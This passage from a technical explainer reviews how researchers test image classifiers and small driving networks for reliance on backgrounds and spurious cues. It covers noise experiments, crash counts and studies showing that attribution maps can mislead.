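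Merging the masks partly solves the first problem. Singla and Feizi gave each pixel its highest value from any of the picture's core masks, and did the same for the spurious masks. They call accuracy with noise on the merged spurious regions "core accuracy", because the core regions stay clean. In four convolutional networks, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on core or spurious regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between the two. However, they didn't match the noise for size, and they used different sets of pictures for the two tests.

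Core accuracy can also differ between classes that the network recognises equally well in clean pictures. The ResNet-50 correctly classified every clean picture of ostriches and triumphal arches. With very strong noise on the spurious regions ($\sigma = 2$), it still recognised about 40 percent of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the dataset to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 features spurious, including all five features in 15 classes. Some of the 42 networks had the same clean accuracy but very different core accuracy.

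### Relative foreground sensitivity

RIVAL10 has fewer classes but much better outlines. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) sorted about 26,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes, such as "ship", "bird" and "truck". They paid workers to outline each whole object, as well as attributes such as beaks and wheels.

To compare networks fairly, the researchers froze each one and trained only a new final layer on the ten classes. Every network then got more than 90 percent of clean test pictures right. If $m$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $n$ is random noise, the two noisy pictures are

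$$x_{\text{fg}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot m), \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = \text{clip}(x + n \odot (1 - m))$$

where "clip" keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. They used seven noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.12 to 0.82, and drew fresh noise ten times for each picture and level.

A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy in either test, so the raw difference between the two would make it look indifferent to where the noise is. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the largest one possible. Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ be accuracy with noise on the object and on the background, and $\bar a$ their average. Relative foreground sensitivity is

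$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

The RFS ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background. Suppose a network gets 80 percent right with background noise and 60 percent with object noise. The average is 70 percent, so the largest possible difference is 60 points (100 against 40), and the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. Another network gets 96 percent right with background noise and 90 percent with object noise. Its difference is only 6 points, but the largest possible difference at an average of 93 percent is 14 points, so its RFS is higher, at 6/14, or 0.43.

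RFS is unreliable when a network makes very few errors. Accuracies of 100 and 99 percent give an RFS of 1, the highest possible value, even though they differ by only one picture in a hundred. Results at low noise levels therefore need some caution.

### Which networks were sensitive to the background

On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, as one would hope. But for ships and birds, background noise often did more harm. The class of object had a large effect on the results.

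The training method also affected RFS. Among convolutional networks, the robust ResNets had by far the lowest RFS, so they were the most sensitive to the background relative to the foreground. SimCLR had the next lowest, and CLIP's training also seemed to reduce RFS. Both methods learn without class labels.

Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ordinary ResNets at low noise levels, but their RFS rose as the noise increased, while the ResNets' stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention toward the object when a picture is badly corrupted. This is possible, but they measured accuracy, not attention. Transformers also tolerate noise better overall, so their RFS at low noise may be based on few errors. Transformers trained on ImageNet alone with heavily altered pictures (DeiT) had a much lower RFS than those trained on a larger collection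 (ViT).

A fixed amount of noise per pixel puts more total noise on a larger region. The extended version of *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* repeated the tests with the total equalised and found nearly identical trends. Unequal total noise is therefore less of a concern for its comparison between networks than for Salient ImageNet's comparison between features.

The results for transformers differ between the two datasets, however. On the larger version of Salient ImageNet, Singla and colleagues found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and that CLIP was highly sensitive when it classified pictures without extra training. RIVAL10 has only ten easy classes, and the CLIP model tested on it had a newly trained final layer. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, so it isn't safe to conclude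 that transformers generally rely less on backgrounds.

### Why robust training can increase reliance on the background

The two datasets do agree that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to irrelevant regions. This is surprising, since researchers had often blamed vulnerability to small, well-chosen changes on spurious cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, offer an explanation based on a linear model that predicts a quantity $y$ as $\theta \cdot x$. If an attacker can add any change $\delta$ of size up to $\epsilon$, the worst squared error is

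$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \big(y - \theta \cdot (x + \delta)\big)^2 = \big(|y - \theta \cdot x| + \epsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small norm $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, and using more inputs can reduce this norm. Suppose a spurious input always equals the core input in the training data. Weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ then give identical predictions. If the attack's total size is limited ($p = q = 2$), using both inputs reduces the norm from 1 to 0.71. The spurious input helps because the attacker has to split the perturbation between the two inputs.

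If the limit applies to each input separately ($p = \infty$, $q = 1$), the relevant norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so using the spurious input has no benefit. It does have a benefit if the spurious input is larger than the core input. For example, if it is twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the spurious input alone gives the same predictions and halves the norm.

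Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested twenty adversarially trained networks on five benchmarks. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, especially when they were trained against attacks with a limit on total size. A spurious cue could also improve resistance to attack, as long as the cue was still present in the test pictures. As with the bold source tag in the previous section, a network can withstand a disturbance partly because it uses an irrelevant input, and then fail when that input changes.

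### What the maps missed

Moayeri and colleagues also used RIVAL10's outlines to check whether attribution maps would have led to the same conclusions. They made Grad-CAM maps, kept the pixels that scored at least half the maximum, and measured how well these overlapped with the object. The main measure was intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.

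The average overlap was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed greatly. Other measures of alignment gave inconsistent rankings. The maps of robust ResNets aligned closely with the object, but these networks had the lowest RFS, so someone choosing a network by its maps might have picked one of those most sensitive to background noise. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that noise tests reveal trends that looking at maps alone does not.

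The maps were no use for ranking the networks, but they helped to explain weaknesses within a class by showing which cues were involved. The researchers sorted pictures by how strongly the maps highlighted the object relative to the background. In the lowest-ranked pictures, the maps highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and bird feeders for birds. Background noise often did the most harm in these two classes.

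The comparison covers only Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and, for transformers, patchy. A squared-gradient map would be a fairer comparison because it directly estimates sensitivity to small noise. Grad-CAM and the noise tests measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't by itself show that the maps are wrong.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Errors caused by background noise have at least three possible explanations, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which one applies. The noise may have obscured a cue that the network uses. It may have affected the output through weights on a region with no useful cue, as in the black border example. Or a patch of grain beside a clean object may be unlike anything in the training data.

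Singla and Feizi added noise to regions instead of blacking them out because black patches are unfamiliar to the network, whereas noise preserves the content and also occurs in real sensors. This makes sense for studying noise, but if the water is still plainly visible, a 46-point drop is better evidence that noise on the water disrupts the network than that the network needs water to recognise a drake. That is still useful to an engineer worried about a noisy camera.

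A small drop is also ambiguous, because a bold cue can survive the noise and the network may have a second cue in the clean region. The scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues found sufficient for a confident answer can also lie both inside and outside the object.

Replacing the background with plain grey, which removes its content completely, helps to separate the explanations. When Moayeri and colleagues did this, robust ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, as the noise tests would predict, while transformers did well. The researchers then retrained each network's final layer on pictures with grey backgrounds, so that the grey was no longer new to that layer. Only the transformers matched their usual accuracy. This makes unfamiliarity a less convincing explanation for the other networks' losses, though their earlier layers had still never trained on such pictures.

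Singla and colleagues trained networks with noise outside the core regions and a penalty on the gradient there, which raised core accuracy by about 12 points without reducing clean accuracy. The networks may have stopped using the background, learned to tolerate the noise, or both.

### Current models

Nobody appears to have published results from either region-noise test on the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, which take both pictures and text. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) still uses Salient ImageNet's labels, but to evaluate a method of explaining classifiers. Recent studies of background reliance mostly replace the background or compare natural photographs.

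The study by Bersch and colleagues, discussed earlier, is the closest successor for classifiers. Its 35 models lost about the same accuracy whether the cut-out objects were on black, white or random-noise backgrounds. The loss therefore probably comes from the missing scenery or the cut-out look rather than from noise in particular. When the models were given only the background, about a quarter of their wrong predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object, compared with about 3 percent by chance.

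Bersch and colleagues also looked inside a transformer for the cause of its errors. It sometimes gave the wrong answer for an object in an unusual setting even though many patches of the picture pointed to the right one. The correct class was among the top five answers in 98.7 percent of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-choice answer fixed 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers, though the researchers chose the rule using the same pictures.

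*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models with ordinary photographs instead of artificial noise. GPT-4 listed cues that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and a detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each cue. The researchers then asked the models whether the object was present. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0 percent of objects when the cue was there and 67.6 percent when it wasn't. Qwen3.5, a small model from 2026, recognised 96.9 percent with the cue and 86.4 percent without it.

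False alarms were also more common with the cue. In ImageNet photographs without the object, Qwen3.5 reported the object 18.8 percent of the time when the cue was present and 1.9 percent when it was absent. These figures are for the worst cue the method found for each class, so an average cue would matter less. Photographs without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as the object being partly hidden.

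In another test, Hosseini and colleagues deleted the patches containing the object before the model processed the picture. On a dataset chosen for its spurious cues, Qwen2-VL, an older model, still reported the object in 50 percent of pictures with a strong cue and 37 percent of pictures without one. Its rate had been below 2 percent in natural photographs with neither the object nor the cue. The researchers attribute the high rates to the unfamiliar look of the edited pictures. The 13-point difference between the two groups is therefore better evidence that the model relies on the cue than the 50 percent rate.

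Robot-control models have the same weakness. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports tests in which a table held one target object and only the background changed. Each model made 50 attempts per background, and the standard models' success rates fell substantially. A version that received images with the background suppressed still succeeded at least 80 percent of the time.

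## Attention maps and crashes in driving networks

A network that steers a car makes many decisions a second, and each one changes what the camera records next. Researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT report that small driving networks whose attribution maps highlight the roadside instead of the road tend to crash when the camera images are noisy. These experiments address the practical worry about noisy sensors more directly than the tests on photographs do, because they count a car leaving the road as the failure. However, the evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and Radu Grosu of TU Wien supervised or co-wrote all of the car studies.

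### Recorded drives and real drives

An open-loop test runs a driving network on recorded video and compares its steering with the human driver's. The network's mistakes don't affect later frames, because the video is already recorded. In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated car, so its mistakes change the car's path and the frames it receives next.

Two networks can do equally well on recordings and very differently on the road. Suppose both predict the curvature of the car's path, which is 1 divided by the turning radius in metres. One network's prediction is always too high by $\delta = 0.001$. The other's is off by the same amount but alternates between too high and too low from frame to frame. Both have a mean squared error of $\delta^2$ on recordings. On a straight road, however, a steady error moves the car sideways by about

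$$\frac{\delta s^2}{2}$$

after $s$ metres, which is 1.25 metres after 50, while the alternating errors almost cancel. A well-trained network would steer back once the camera showed the car off-centre. But human drivers rarely drift that far, so recordings contain few frames that test this.

Sensor noise can cause both kinds of error. Noise that changes independently from frame to frame makes the steering jitter, but the jitter largely averages out. Noise can also shift the average output, because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU's input would be 0 without noise, adding zero-mean normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises its average output to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. This shift is present in every frame, so it can steadily bias the steering in one direction. The earlier linear approximation for small noise omits this shift.

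### Four networks on a forest track

The best-known experiment, in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, put four networks in control of a Toyota Prius. Hasani (2020) describes it in more detail in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, the dissertation behind that study.

The researchers designed the neural circuit policy (NCP), a network whose wiring loosely follows the nervous system of a small worm. It has 19 control neurons and 253 connections. Its neurons are called liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons because how fast they react depends on their input. The researchers compared the NCP with an LSTM and a simpler recurrent network called a CT-RNN, each with 64 neurons, and with a convolutional network that has no memory of earlier frames.

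The figure of 19 neurons leaves out the convolutional layers, which hold most of the network's trainable parameters. These layers have 79,420 parameters and turn each camera image into 32 values, which the NCP then turns into steering. The LSTM and the CT-RNN had convolutional layers of the same design. The NCP itself has 1,065 trainable parameters, compared with 24,897 for the LSTM.

On five hours of recorded driving around Boston, the LSTM had the lowest error, at 3.17, but it was effectively tied with the NCP, at 3.22, because the standard deviation between test splits was nearly 4. The LSTM's lead was clearer on recordings from the test track, where its error was 3.70, compared with 4.62 for the CT-RNN, 5.09 for the NCP and 6.44 for the convolutional network. Someone choosing a network from these recordings would have picked the LSTM.

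The test track was a private forest road, narrower than public roads and without lane markings. According to the researchers' notes on their code, *Neural Circuit Policies*, no network trained on public roads did well there, so the researchers retrained all four on 94 minutes of driving on the track. Each network then drove at about 16 kilometres an hour, for five laps with clean images and two at each of three noise levels. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash.

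The noise had a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), equivalent to standard deviations of 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55. A working camera in daylight produces far less noise. All the networks received the same sequence of noise, which makes the comparison fairer. Hasani reports that the NCP stayed on the road much better than the others as the noise increased. But the samples are small, with two noisy laps per level according to the text and three according to a figure caption.

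### What the four maps marked

Hasani made the maps with VisualBackProp, which shows activity in the convolutional layers and does not use the steering output. The NCP's map was brightest at the road's horizon. The LSTM's map usually highlighted the roadsides but changed with the light. The CT-RNN's map was inconsistent and also depended heavily on the light. The convolutional network's map highlighted the roadsides rather than the road.

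The network with the best map also drove best under noise, which seems to fit the theory, but nobody measured how much of each map fell on the road. In AIhub's *new sparse rnn architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani called the NCP's focus on the curbside and the horizon "highly desirable", while the LSTM's focus on the roadside counted against it. The edge of the road and the strip beside it are next to each other and hard to tell apart on a map with soft edges. Knowing which network drove well may make the difference easier to see.

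The CT-RNN also complicates the link between attention maps and crashes. Hasani illustrates two places on the track where networks crashed at the highest noise level. The LSTM and the convolutional network left the road at both, while the NCP and the CT-RNN did not. The CT-RNN therefore got through the same bends as the NCP, which had the best map, even though its own map was inconsistent. Two incidents can't establish a crash rate, but they are the examples the dissertation offers to connect maps with crashes.

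The networks differed in other ways that could explain the crashes. The convolutional network receives only the current frame, so it can't use earlier frames to smooth out a corrupted one. The LSTM has a memory, but Hasani suspects that such a memory can pick up accidental long-term patterns in the training drives, whereas keeping to a lane requires only the last few seconds. Either explanation could be right even if all four networks had relied on the same part of the image.

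The networks were also trained differently. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was 20 times lower for the NCP's convolutional layers than for the other networks. The NCP trained for 55 passes through the data and the LSTM for 12. Since VisualBackProp maps only the convolutional layers, some of the difference between the maps may come from these settings rather than from the 19 neurons. *Neural Circuit Policies* explains that the researchers chose by hand which stage of training to use on the car, weighing low error on held-out recordings against how well they expected the network to generalise. This was sensible, but it adds another judgement to a comparison of only four networks.

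In 2021 several of the same researchers tested the networks on simulated drones, which had to reach a target, chase a moving one or follow a series of markers. Zewe reports that the NCPs did no better than other networks on simple tasks in good weather, but did better on harder ones, such as chasing an object through a rainstorm. Hasani said that only the NCPs kept their attention on the object of interest in every environment. Rain and fog are more realistic disturbances than pixel noise, and the result suggests that the NCPs' advantage isn't limited to one forest road. But it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from attention rather than the design, because the networks again differed in both.

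### Five networks in a simulator

*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) later varied the wiring and the type of neuron separately. It compared LTC neurons with CT-RNN neurons, using either the sparse NCP wiring or full wiring, in which every neuron connects to every other.

The two types of neuron differ in how a signal $y$ from one neuron affects the state $x$ of the next. CT-RNNs correspond to electrical synapses and LTCs to chemical ones, whose currents are

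$$I_{\text{electrical}} = g\,(y - x), \qquad I_{\text{chemical}} = g\,S(ay + b)\,(e - x)$$

Here $g$, $a$, $b$ and $e$ are learned constants, and $S$ rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. A larger disturbance in $y$ always produces a larger change in the current in an electrical synapse, but a chemical synapse limits the effect of $y$. LTC networks might therefore withstand noise better for a reason unrelated to which parts of the image they rely on. The CT-RNNs in the experiment also apply a function that levels off, but only after adding the signals together.

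The researchers trained the networks on recordings of human driving in summer and winter. They added artificial situations in which the car points the wrong way and has to recover, because ordinary recordings lack these. They tested the networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds new camera views from real recordings, so that the view changes with the network's steering. Each network drove 125 times per season at each noise level, and a run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

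Four of the five networks never crashed on clean images or at a noise variance of 0.1. The fifth, the fully connected CT-RNN, crashed in 2 percent of winter runs without noise, and in 9 percent of summer runs and 6 percent of winter runs at a variance of 0.1. At a variance of 0.2, all five crashed in some runs. The table shows those results beside the error on recordings and the researchers' description of each map.

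| Network | Areas marked on the map | Error on recordings | Summer crashes | Winter crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse LTC, 19 neurons | relevant only | 0.173 | 11% | 1% |
| Fully connected LTC, 19 neurons | some irrelevant | 0.200 | 18% | 2% |
| Sparse CT-RNN, 19 neurons | relevant only | 0.174 | 20% | 8% |
| Sparse CT-RNN, 64 neurons | relevant only | 0.163 | 5% | 3% |
| Fully connected CT-RNN, 64 neurons | some irrelevant | 0.219 | 68% | 25% |

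The fully connected CT-RNN is the best example of why inspecting attention maps is useful. Its map highlighted irrelevant areas, and it crashed in about two thirds of summer runs under heavy noise. The sparse CT-RNN of the same size had a focused map and crashed in only 5 percent of these runs. The two LTC networks differ in the same direction, but by much less.

But among the five networks, a more focused map did not always mean fewer crashes. The 19-neuron CT-RNN had a focused map and crashed in 20 percent of summer runs, while the fully connected LTC, whose map included irrelevant areas, crashed in 18 percent, a difference of two or three runs. In winter the CT-RNN crashed 10 times and the fully connected LTC 2 or 3 times. An inspector who rejected networks with unfocused maps would have discarded the fully connected LTC and kept the CT-RNN, which was no safer in summer and probably less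 safe in winter.

The maps picked out the worst network, but so did several simpler checks. The fully connected CT-RNN had the highest error on recordings, was the only network to crash on clean images, and had neuron activity that followed the bends of the road least closely. Ranking the networks by their error on recordings gives the same order as ranking them by summer crashes, except for one swapped neighbouring pair. This is the opposite of what happened with the LSTM on the forest track. The similarity between the rankings is weak evidence, because most of the differences in error are no larger than the variation between trained copies of the same network. With only five networks, some measure is likely to match the crash rates by chance, and that applies to map focus as well.

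The noise also covered the whole image, including the road, so even the fully connected CT-RNN's crashes don't show that noise on irrelevant areas caused them. Noise on the road could have caused the crashes, or the network's recurrent part could have amplified small errors from anywhere in the image. The tests on photographs separated these possibilities by adding noise to the object and the background in turn. Tests in VISTA could do the same by adding noise only beside the road.

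Deciding what a good map looks like is also difficult. Farsang and colleagues found that the maps mostly marked the road itself in summer and its edges in winter. They reasonably accept both as relevant, since snow can make the edge the easiest thing to see. But an inspector who had learned from summer maps that the middle of the road should be bright could reject a network that drives well in winter.

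### Where a map points and how stable it is

The driving studies also measure how much a network's map of an image changes when noise is added to the image, which is different from how focused the map is. The more alike the clean and noisy maps are, the more stable the network's attention is supposed to be.

The usual measure is structural similarity, or SSIM. With the settings that Hasani used, the similarity of a clean map $x$ and a noisy map $y$ is

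$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average brightnesses of the maps, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical maps score 1.

This formula doesn't account for where the road is. A network gets a perfect score if its map marks the same bush with and without noise, but a low score if noise moves the marked area from the left edge of the road to the right edge. So high stability is no evidence that a network uses the right inputs. Of the two properties, the researchers in the 2020 study measured only stability.

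A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the map has moved, either. Suppose noise makes every part of a map half as bright and changes nothing else. Ignoring the small constants, the comparison of averages gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.8$$

and the comparison of variation gives 0.8 as well, so the SSIM is 0.64, even though the map points to exactly the same places. Rescaling each map to its own maximum can easily cause this if the noise creates one very bright pixel.

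There is still good reason to expect stability to be related to safe driving. If noise hardly changes the output of the convolutional layers, the recurrent part receives nearly the same information and should steer in nearly the same way. But VisualBackProp averages over the feature maps in each layer, so one pattern can replace another in the same place without changing the attribution map. The map also leaves out the recurrent part, which may amplify a small change or dampen a large one.

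Hasani found that the NCP had the most stable maps of the four networks on the forest track, which agrees with its crash record. Farsang and colleagues found that the sparse LTC network had the most stable maps, but at a variance of 0.2 that network crashed in 11 percent of summer runs, compared with 5 percent for the sparse CT-RNN with 64 neurons. The difference, about 14 crashes against 6, could be partly chance, but it doesn't support using map stability to choose between good networks.

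Comparing the driving itself with and without noise would be more direct. Farsang and colleagues did this at a noise variance of 0.1, where only the fully connected CT-RNN crashed. In summer, its routes with and without noise had a similarity of 0.911, while the other networks scored between 0.962 and 0.971. In winter, it scored 0.970, in the middle of the others' range, despite crashing in 6 percent of runs. An average over many runs can hide a few bad ones, so these similarity scores can't replace a count of crashes.

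### A small car with a depth camera

In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) ran the next test with a physical car, one tenth of normal size, on indoor tracks marked out with pipes. Its camera recorded both colour and depth, the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A person drove the car around five tracks with a steering wheel and pedals, producing about 100,000 labelled frames.

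The researchers built 20 designs by combining five ways of processing the images with four kinds of recurrent network. One of the five used colour alone. Early fusion added depth as a fourth channel to red, green and blue, and late fusion processed colour and depth separately before joining the results. The other two used depth to adjust where the last convolutional layer samples the colour image.

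Error on recorded driving was again a poor guide to how well a network drove the car. The late-fusion LSTM had the lowest error of all 20 designs but failed to complete five laps of the test track without crashing. Only four of the designs that the researchers tried on the car completed the laps without a crash: an early-fusion LSTM, a late-fusion network with another kind of recurrent cell, and one network of each of the two depth-adjusted types. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.1, three of the four crashed, each at a different point. Only the early-fusion LSTM kept driving, and it also handled variances of 0.2 and 0.3.

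The network that kept the car on the track had clearly more stable maps than the other three at the first noise level. Their similarity to the clean maps was 86 percent at a variance of 0.1, 75 percent at 0.2 and 67 percent at 0.3. This is the best evidence that map stability is associated with robust driving, but one success among four networks isn't enough to establish how reliable the relationship is. The results also don't establish a safe minimum for similarity, since the car stayed on the track even at 67 percent.

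The locations marked on the maps were less informative. All four networks' maps marked the road. The early-fusion LSTM's map marked more distant parts of it, while the other three marked the road directly ahead, with some emphasis on the right-hand side. Using more distant parts of the road is a plausible advantage, but an inspector checking for irrelevant inputs would have had no reason to reject the three networks that crashed.

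Clement and colleagues also examined a colour-only LSTM that had crashed on clean images. Just before the crash, its map marked the area in front of the car evenly instead of concentrating on the turn, and they hypothesise that this contributed to the crash. It should remain a hypothesis, because they already knew where the car had crashed when they looked at the map. Someone who knows the result can use almost any map to explain it. If the map had been bright at the turn, they could have blamed the network for ignoring the road directly ahead. A stronger test would be to predict from the maps of clean laps where each car will crash, and only then add the noise.

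In 2020, an LSTM drove badly under disturbance, but in this experiment an LSTM was the only network to withstand noise. The LTC networks tested on the car had the same 19-neuron layout as the original NCP, yet none of them completed five clean laps. The track, camera and training were all different, so this doesn't refute the 2020 result, but it does mean that the type of network alone doesn't explain the LSTM's failure or the NCP's success.

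### Nine kinds of recurrent cell

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) compared nine kinds of recurrent cell on the same lane-keeping task. Every network had 19 fully connected neurons, so the wiring could not account for differences between their attention maps. Farsang and Grosu trained each kind three times and compared 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy maps for each season.

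The most stable maps came from liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance (LRC) cells, which extend the LTC with a second quantity that depends on the input. The two versions of the LRC network also had the lowest errors on recordings, 0.139 and 0.142. But the study reports no crash rates under noise. It treats a stable map as a sign of robustness, an assumption that the earlier crash counts had put in doubt.

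In summer, the study's maps for several fully connected networks lay mostly on the road, so sparse wiring isn't necessary for a focused map. One of these was an LTC network with 19 neurons, the same design whose map had included irrelevant areas in the 2024 experiment. The two descriptions could both be accurate, since a map can lie mostly on the road and still include other things, and the training was different. Even so, the difference between two studies by the same researchers makes it hard to treat focus as a fixed property of a design.

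The LSTM's attention map marked irrelevant areas in both seasons, yet its error on recordings was lower than the LTC network's (0.145 compared with 0.181). If the LSTM was using the roadside, this apparently helped it on recordings, as a spurious cue would. The LSTM is therefore a good candidate for a crash test under noise, or for one in which the roadside changes and the road stays the same.

All of these networks are small, and the results may not carry over to large ones. Farsang and Grosu tried adding neurons to the networks with simpler cells, so that every network would have about the same number of adjustable weights, but found that the larger networks were harder to interpret. They kept every network at 19 neurons because they think having few neurons forces each one to learn something more meaningful.

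## How attribution maps mislead

The driving studies treated a bright roadside on an attribution map as a sign that the network relied on the roadside. That inference fails if the map is wrong. A map can give a false alarm, by highlighting an input the network does not rely on, or a miss, by failing to highlight one it does. In the horse example, two cues hid each other and produced a miss. Watermarks are the standard example of a fault that maps expose, but they can also produce false alarms.

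### Watermarks that stand out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark means that a network has learned to use it. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the "tied" version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a pale, translucent logo laid over them as a watermark. In the "random" version, half of each had it, and in the "absent" version, none did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random starts and five random splits of the pictures.

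Only the networks trained on the tied version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same arrangement, 0.79 when the watermark was random and 0.86 when it was absent. The networks trained on the random version scored 0.89 on all three kinds of test.

The researchers then gave every network the same test pictures twice, once with the watermark and once without. They made maps with integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (a randomised relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution (a variant of the input gradient that passes back only positive signals). For each map, they divided the average score in the watermark area $W$ by the average over all $n$ pixels:

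$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|}$$

A value of 2 means a watermark pixel got twice the score of an average pixel. The table gives the average value for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Watermark tied to dogs in training | Random in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
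| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.99 and 1.24. So every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and most strongly for the networks trained without watermarks. An inspector would probably have concluded that they all relied on it. A simple edge filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and uses no network, gave 1.79. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much something stands out in the picture.

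Across all the pictures, the presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been tied or random in training explained only 2 or 3 percent. The second figure understates how much information the maps contain, because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those groups accounts for much of the variation. Among watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors imply a figure of roughly 10 to 20 percent, depending on the method. The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, but using it requires a comparison network known not to rely on the watermark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) judged methods by comparisons of this kind, between pairs of networks and pairs of inputs, and found some methods more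 prone to false alarms than others.

The bright watermarks in the last column may not be entirely misleading. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the tied test pictures, so the watermark disturbed their outputs. A map that highlights it correctly shows what the output depended on, but an inspector would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. The networks trained with random watermarks are a clearer case of false alarm. If the watermark had consistently pushed their scores toward one class, their AUC would have fallen when pictures with and without it were mixed, but it hardly fell.

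Some of the highlighting comes from how the pictures are coded. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 0 as white and 1 as black, instead of the reverse. The networks did equally well, but LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area a lower score with the watermark than without it, even for networks that relied on the watermark. This happened because the formulas for both methods in effect multiply by a pixel's distance from zero, and a pale watermark is far from zero in the usual coding but close to it in the reversed one. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

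Attribution methods failed in a similar way in a second study. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned to use lightness to predict the label, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the two were no longer linked. Dark and light were equally informative, but four of the five methods gave the lightness values less importance in dark pictures and more in light ones, whatever the network had learned.

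Clark and colleagues call for a re-evaluation of earlier successes, and they single out the source tag on the horse photographs. That finding still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also moved the tag, and this changed the classifier's prediction. The map alone would have been weak evidence, even though the tag was bright on it. Clark and colleagues' study is also limited, because it used one small network design for each task and default settings, and it didn't test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion.

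### Uninformative inputs that help

A network trained on images with random watermarks could classify them more accurately by using the watermarks. For example, a translucent watermark over a cat's face brightens the pixels underneath, and subtracting the watermark recovers the face. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps remove unwanted variation from an input that does.

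The flickering lamp discussed earlier had this structure. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $d$ be a disturbance that is independent of the label and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network receives two inputs:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The second input is useless for guessing $y$, because $d$ is independent of it. A linear score is

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 = w_1 y + (w_1 + w_2)\, d$$

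The output equals $y$ for every disturbance only if $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. Kindermans and colleagues express the same requirement geometrically by saying that the weights must be orthogonal to the pattern of the disturbance, which here is $(1, 1)$.

The classifier never makes an error with these weights, but without $x_2$ its score is $y + d$, which has the wrong sign with probability $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16 percent.

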